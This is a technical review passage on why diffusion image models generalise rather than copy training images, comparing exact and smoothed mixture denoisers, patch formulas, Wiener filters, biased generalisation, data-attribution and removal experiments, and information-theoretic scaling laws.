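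A shared covariance does not guarantee agreement either. Li, Dai and Qu found that the filter computed from 1,094 portraits generates nearly the same faces as the filter computed from 35,000. But large networks trained on two separate sets of 1,094 copied their own training images, and agreed only after early stopping or a drastic cut in capacity. Favero and colleagues later saw the same agreement with sets of 2,048 portraits, before the networks began copying. So a small dataset can contain most of the shared structure, but whether a network uses it depends on capacity and training time.

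Two models can also agree closely without having learned the most important features of the data. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) analyses a linear generator for data with variance 1 in every direction except one, which has variance 1 + β. That direction represents a hidden factor that organises the data, such as the pose of a face. Two generators fitted to separate datasets produce increasingly similar samples as n approaches and passes d, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 at n = d and about 0.94 at n = 4d. However, they begin to find the special direction only when n exceeds d/β². For β = 0.5 this threshold is 4d, so the similarity reaches about 0.94 before either generator begins to learn the factor.

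Real images need a different test, because they contain a few broad, high-variance components that are easy to find and that hide the effect. Maillard and Goldt therefore converted images to spatial frequencies and removed the differences in variance between frequencies. When they did this to the pictures that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated, the main factor in the resulting data appeared abruptly as the training set grew, while the similarity between networks rose gradually. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation only as independence from the particular training set, which leaves open whether the answer the networks share is right.

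### Stored images and shared features

The two kinds of description can correspond to different weights in a network. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a denoiser with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained at a single noise level. Each unit has a weight vector with the same dimension as an image. If there are at least as many units as training images and the images are well separated, the training loss has a local minimum at which each image is stored, rescaled, in one unit. A noisy version of a training image then activates mainly the unit that stores that image, which gives a "spiky" pattern of activity.

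With fewer units and images in dense clusters, the weights at a local minimum instead span the main directions of variation within each cluster. Without a weight penalty, the shrinkage factors have the form λ/(λ + σ²), so the network applies a separate Wiener filter to each cluster. Activity then spreads over many units. When some clusters are dense and others sparse, one network can filter in the dense clusters and copy training images in the sparse ones, which matches Merger and Goldt's finding that networks copy mostly in sparse regions.

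The theorem shows that these minima exist, but not that training finds them. Its proof also assumes that the mean images of any two clusters have a negative inner product. When the network copies its training images, each image is its own cluster, and at most d + 1 images can satisfy this assumption. Experiments support the result even when this assumption does not hold. The weights of a network trained on five portraits were recognisable faces, while a network trained on 10,000 learned statistics shared across the images.

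Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in much larger models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4. Activity inside these networks was concentrated in a few units when the output was a copy and spread more evenly when it was new. They used this difference to detect copies without seeing the user's text prompt. They also tried to edit images by adding vectors to the internal activity, which worked well on new images but poorly on copies.

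## Does the kernel reading explain generalisation?

The kernel reading of diffusion models is the claim that a trained network builds its outputs by averaging stored training examples, weighted by their similarity to the input. As an argument, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The function that minimises the training loss is the denoiser of the exact mixture.
2. Trained networks approximate the function that minimises their training loss.
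3. Trained networks are therefore approximately mixtures centred on their training examples, and the images they generate are copies or blends of those examples.

The first premise is a theorem, but the second is an empirical claim whose truth depends on the size of the network, the number of training images and the length of training.

### Which networks approximate the exact mixture

*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on U-Nets with 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, trained on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet images, with copies counted by the one-third rule. For each network size, the paper estimates a critical training-set size, which grew roughly in proportion to the network's width. Almost every sample was a copy when the training set was far below the critical size, about half were copies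 at a quarter of that size, and none were just above it. The conclusion that these models memorise therefore holds for networks with few training images for their size, but not for image generators trained on large datasets.

The argument also depends on what "approximate" means. Song and colleagues found that a network can closely match the exact mixture on noised training images but still differ from it on the inputs a sampler visits. The conclusion follows only if the network also matches the mixture on those inputs, in which case it copies its training images.

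The exact mixture does not produce blends, because its sampler ends on a single training image. Blends appear only if something changes the mixture.

### From the exact mixture to a modified one

A weaker claim is that networks approximate a modified mixture. Kaiser and Kollmann study a simple case, with training points and validation points alternating around a circle. To imitate an imperfect network, they blur each training point with Gaussian noise of size δ and use the best denoiser for the blurred data:

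D_δ(x; σ) = [δ²x + σ²D*(x; √(σ² + δ²))] / (σ² + δ²).

With this formula, the gap between validation and training errors is largest at intermediate noise and widens when δ shrinks or the points become sparser. The image networks they tested show the same pattern.

The formula also determines what a sampler produces. In terms of the noise variable √(σ² + δ²), the sampler follows the flow of the exact mixture but stops early, at noise level δ. Each sample is therefore a training point plus noise of size δ. Whether the samples are copies of training points or lie scattered far from the circle depends only on δ, which is an input to the model.

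Other modified mixtures have the same limitation, because the smoothing width or the patch size decides whether they copy. "A weighted average of training data" describes a copying model and a generating one equally well, so an explanation of generalisation has to say why a network has its particular modification. Four questions help to judge how far a formula does this:

- Does it predict the outputs of networks that played no part in fitting it?
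- Do its settings follow from the data or a theory, or did researchers tune them?
- Does it distinguish a network that copies from one that generates new images?
- Does it predict what changes when a training example is missing?

### Predictions for other networks

The path-kernel sum reproduces the output of the network whose training run supplied the kernel. It has no settings to tune, because every part of it is measured. Applying it to a second network requires that network's own training run, so the formula describes outputs instead of predicting them. Very wide networks are an exception, because researchers can calculate their kernel before training.

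Smoothed mixtures over whole images predict the networks' outputs, but poorly for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the networks' samples were less similar to samples from the smoothed mixture of Scarvelis and colleagues than to samples from the exact mixture. The smoothing widths are only partly derived. Gabriel and colleagues leave out the constants in their best width, and the width in Chen's theorem depends on how closely the network fits the training loss.

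Patch mixtures do best on new networks, but this is weak evidence that networks store examples, because the Wiener filter reaches a similar r² without storing any images. Most versions also take their patch sizes from the network they are supposed to explain. The version by Lukoianov and colleagues does not, but its results depend heavily on a threshold the researcher has to choose. The best patch sizes roughly match the collapse formula, which suggests that a theory could supply these sizes, but researchers have not yet derived a rule from this match.

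### Between copying and generating

Networks that copy training images and networks that generate new ones both have a path-kernel sum, so its existence cannot distinguish them. A patch mixture with fixed settings cannot distinguish them either, because it has no term for the network's size or training time.

A smoothed mixture's bandwidth can vary between the memorising and generalising cases. This matters because networks can depend on their particular training images long before they copy any. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) compared images generated from the same starting noise by 15 U-Nets trained on sets of 1,024 greyscale CelebA portraits. The images from networks with different training sets became more alike early in training, then began to diverge while the test loss was still falling. Near the lowest test loss, some generated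 portraits closely resembled a training image, but at no point in training did as many as one sample in 1,000 count as a copy under the one-third rule.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues call this phase biased generalisation. They study it on 16-symbol sequences generated by a four-level grammar, for which they can compute the best denoiser exactly. They split the loss on each training example into one part that measures how well the network matches the exact denoiser and another that measures how far it leans towards the particular clean sequence that produced the noisy input. On new data the second part averages to zero, so it does not affect the test loss. On training data, the network can reduce it by favouring the stored sequences. Both parts fall during the biased phase.

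They also noised sequences partway and had the trained network restore them. At the checkpoint where samples were least biased, it restored training sequences and new ones equally well. At the checkpoint with the lowest test loss, it restored both kinds better than before, but it was clearly better at restoring training sequences than new ones.

Their explanation is that networks learn short-range structure first, and a modest dataset is enough to determine it. If the dataset is not enough to determine the next level of structure, the network learns a version that depends on its particular training examples but is still accurate enough to reduce the test loss. With 5,000 sequences the network resolved about two levels of the grammar before the bias appeared, and with 12,000 about three. With 70,000 it nearly resolved all four, and the bias was negligible.

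The same drift appears without a network. Garnier-Brun and colleagues built a mixture over the training sequences, with one parameter controlling how sharply probability concentrates on them. At the sharpness with the lowest test loss, the samples were already closer to the training data than new sequences from the grammar would be. A related effect appears in the earlier 50-dimensional Gaussian example, where the best bandwidth for density estimation lies below the collapse level.

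A smoothed mixture can therefore model the gradual onset of memorisation with a single parameter. But because such a simple formula also produces biased generalisation, observing this drift in a network does not show how the network computes its outputs.

Kaiser and Kollmann measured a different kind of intermediate case, which they call structural memorisation: a systematic difference in a model's behaviour on training and unseen images, whether or not any sample is a copy. They took half-finished samples from a model trained on ImageNet, had it predict the clean image in one step, and compared each prediction with its 20 nearest neighbours of the same class, using features from the image-recognition network DINOv2. The predictions were closer to training images than to validation images, and the difference grew with longer training and larger models. Similarity to validation images did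 not fall, so the models became more faithful to the data in general as well as more biased towards their training images. Kaiser and Kollmann caution that the result may depend on the choice of features and reference images.

They also trained class-conditional models on CIFAR-10, using classes they made by clustering the images. Dividing the same images into more classes widened the gap between validation and training errors, mainly at higher noise levels. A mixture predicts this too, because it has fewer examples to average for each label. The effect was weaker than in the circle example, probably because a real network shares its parameters between classes.

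### What a missing example should change

In the exact mixture, removing example i rescales the remaining weights so that they again sum to one. The denoiser then changes by

wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ) · (D*(x; σ) − xᵢ).

Removing an example that has almost no weight barely changes the output, but removing one that has nearly all the weight changes the output to a different image. Every sample from the exact mixture therefore has a single source whose removal would change it, no matter how large the dataset is.

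The formulas disagree when the training points are −1 and +1. At x = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, removing the point at +1 changes the output of the empirical denoiser from 0.98 to −1. The linear denoiser ax still returns 0.18, because its coefficient depends only on the mean square of the data, which is 1 with either point or both. The path-kernel sum attributes half of the 0.18 to each point, and after the removal the remaining point's contribution doubles. Path-kernel contributions therefore describe how one training run reached its result, but they do not predict the result of a run with different data.

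Scarvelis and Solomon (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, turn the closed-form score into a prediction for real networks. If new data with noised density q and score s_q make up a small share η of the training distribution, the best score changes by about

η · q(x; σ)/p(x; σ) · (s_q(x; σ) − s(x; σ)),

where p and s are the original density and score. The method takes s from the trained network and calculates p from it. Integrating these changes along the sampling path predicts how a generated image will move.

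To test the prediction, they retrained networks with 10% new data, using portraits that matched "a photo of an old man" for CelebA and printed characters for handwritten digits. The median correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.46 for the portraits and 0.31 for the digits. A baseline that matched old samples to the new distribution by optimal transport reached 0.04 and 0.15. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variance, so the theory gives the direction of change only roughly. They tested adding a large block of similar images, which is an easier case than removing one.

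### Patch weights and groups of images

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, use the softmax weights of Kamb and Ganguli's patch formula to estimate which training images influenced a generated one, without using the network. They add noise to the generated image, compare each of its patches with every patch in the training set, and sum the 100 largest weights for each training image. They repeat this at five noise levels and combine the result with a half-resolution version.

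The evaluation used new networks trained on 64 random halves of each dataset, three per half. The summed influence scores of the images in a half should predict how well the networks trained on that half denoise a given image. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses for generated images, in per cent.

| Method | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
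| Pixel similarity | 5.4 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Similarity of CLIP image features | 4.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Patch weights | 15.9 | 7.4 | 13.9 |
| TracInCP (gradient products summed over checkpoints) | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| D-TRAK (gradient method designed for diffusion models) | 18.8 | 11.1 | 16.8 |

The patch weights did far better than similarity between whole images and came close to the best gradient method, which uses the trained network. This supports the view that patches matter more than whole images. TracInCP, which resembles a coarse path-kernel sum, did badly. But all the correlations are low, and Zhao and colleagues chose the patch sizes and other settings to maximise the same score on held-out images.

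For each of 60 generated images, Zhao and colleagues also removed the 1,000 training images ranked highest by each method, retrained the network and generated the image again from the same noise. On the set of 5,000, where this removes a fifth of the data, the median pixel distance between the old and new images was 8.4 with patch weights, 7.7 with D-TRAK and 6.7 with CLIP similarity. Large groups of training images clearly influence individual samples. Because the patch-weight method ignores the network, it gives the same scores for a model that copies and one that does not. They accept this and describe the scores as a principled guess about any model trained on the data.

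### Removing one image, person or artist

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested how generated images change when one unit of training data is removed. A unit is one image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. For each generated image, they computed what the model would have produced from the same noise without each unit in turn. The largest resulting change is the image's counterfactual radius. A small radius means that no single unit was responsible for the image.

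Training a separate model without each unit would take too much compute, so the ensemble averages the denoisers of several networks instead. Each unit has its own code of zeros and ones that determines which networks train on it. Dropping every network that trained on a unit removes that unit from the ensemble. All codes contain the same number of ones, so at least one remaining network trained on any other unit. Twelve networks allow 924 codes with six ones each, enough for the 744 artists in one example.

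Across 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections, the average radius fell as a power law in the number of training images. The law fitted well when the change was measured in pixels (R² = 0.85) and less well when it was measured in the features of an image-recognition model (R² = 0.59). The radius also fell for people and artists, and for models given text prompts or class labels.

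The radius could shrink just because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. One experiment tested this by dividing the MNIST digits into 96 units and training on subsets of different sizes, so that each unit was always about 1% of the data. The radius still fell between 256 and 8,192 images, although a unit grew from about three images to about 85. The effect of removing a fixed share of the data also shrinks for a plain average over n values. Removing a random group of m values shifts the average by about s√m/n, where s is the spread of the values, so if m/n is fixed, the shift is proportional to 1/√n.

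Using ensembles also raises concerns. Removing a unit also removes several networks, which probably exaggerates the change, and when data are scarce, averaging makes images blurrier than those from single networks. Dai and Gifford therefore trained 1,282 ordinary models on 256 or 1,024 MNIST digits, leaving out at most one image per model. The radius again fell with more data. For the larger datasets, the evidence comes only from ensembles.

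A second measurement is directly relevant to similarity kernels. Dai and Gifford attributed each generated image to its nearest training image, removed the corresponding unit and checked whether the new output still had the same nearest neighbour. If it did, the attribution was wrong, because the model without that unit had never seen the image. After a correction for chance, the rate of wrong attributions rose with the size of the dataset. A model trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose nearest neighbour was a painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's works changed the picture considerably. With 50,000 artworks, a picture closest to a landscape by Thomas Jones hardly changed when his works were removed.

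The exact mixture predicts the opposite, because the nearest training image is always the true source. Patch mixtures fit the result better. If m similar patches share the weight equally, removing one changes their average by an amount roughly proportional to 1/m, and m grows with the dataset. The Wiener filter also predicts a decline, since one image barely affects the covariance of a large set. The removal experiments therefore rule out the exact mixture for networks with large training sets, but they do not show whether those networks average patches or rely on shared statistics such as the covariance.

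They also do not show that samples are independent of the training data as a whole. In the linear example, removing either point leaves the output unchanged, but removing both leaves no training data. Dai and Gifford likewise write that their results do not rule out attribution to larger subsets, and that one can always attribute an image to the entire training set. They suspect that the decline happens because many images share features, so others can replace any one of them. If so, removing near-duplicates from a dataset could make samples from models trained on it easier to attribute.

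With black-and-white digits, where outputs can match exactly, 14 of 3,731 samples stayed identical whichever unit was missing. Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution to single images, people or artists is practically impossible for current commercial models. Their conclusion extrapolates from at most 162,770 images to around a billion, and it applies to typical samples. They note that models trained on such large sets still produce near-identical copies at a rate of about one in a million.

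### What networks learn before they memorise

Marion and Wu argue it is largely settled that large diffusion models do not copy their training data because practical training stops long before memorisation begins. They think the open question is what a network learns before that point, and how its samples become both new and faithful. They therefore consider two popular kinds of theory less urgent. One bounds the errors that accumulate during sampling when the score is nearly right, and the other proves that the loss minimiser within a limited class of functions approaches the true distribution. They reject the second as an explanation of practical success because standard networks have the capacity to memorise.

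That objection is too general. Even after unusually long training, Gu and colleagues' default network could memorise only a small part of CIFAR-10, so capacity and training time are hard to separate. Marion and Wu acknowledge that their CIFAR-10 experiments may not scale to larger systems.

Biased generalisation also complicates the account, because stopping training at the lowest test loss prevents copying but allows the network to lean towards its training images. The separation of the training and test losses is an earlier signal, and Marion and Wu use it to define the onset of memorisation. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' artificial data, the part of the loss that produces this separation starts to fall markedly in the biased phase.

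Closed-form formulas are candidate answers to Marion and Wu's question because each describes what a network might compute before it copies its training data. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers had long regarded locality and equivariance as technical limitations that kept diffusion models from making perfect replicas. Kamb and Ganguli derived a formula from these two properties that predicts even specific errors in individual images, which is a strong argument for such theories.

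Pai and colleagues measure model information, which is how much a generated sample reveals about which of several networks, trained on different data, produced it. It is high when the networks copy their training data and low when they agree with each other. The paper derives a prediction for it from a linear model that learns only the covariance of N examples in d dimensions. When N is below d, each direction missing from the data adds a fixed amount of information. When N is above d, model information falls as d²/(4N).

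This derivation gives a sharp transition at N = d, but in real networks the transition is gradual. Pai and colleagues therefore divided the data into groups of dimensions that stop being memorised at different training-set sizes. They fitted the resulting law, which has nine parameters, to three network sizes and used it to predict the results for a larger network trained on 250,000 images, more than any training set used in the fit. The measured information was within 7% of the prediction and the FID within 15%, and no sample was a copy, as predicted. Replacing the derived curve with a generic one gave a worse fit.

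The scaling law has fitted parameters, but it predicts how an unseen network behaves and distinguishes copying from generating. However, it contains no similarity kernel and cannot predict individual pictures. It also does not explain fidelity, because it links information to FID through a separate regression. Just above the critical training-set size, the networks' samples were new but blurred, and their FID was at a local peak. Patch formulas have the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

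Marion and Wu suggest separating novelty from fidelity by testing how well a model follows a text prompt that was absent from its training data. For such a prompt, the exact mixture has no components, and the training loss does not constrain the output. Any sensible image the network generates must then come from what it learned across other prompts. A formula that averages only the examples with a matching prompt cannot describe this.
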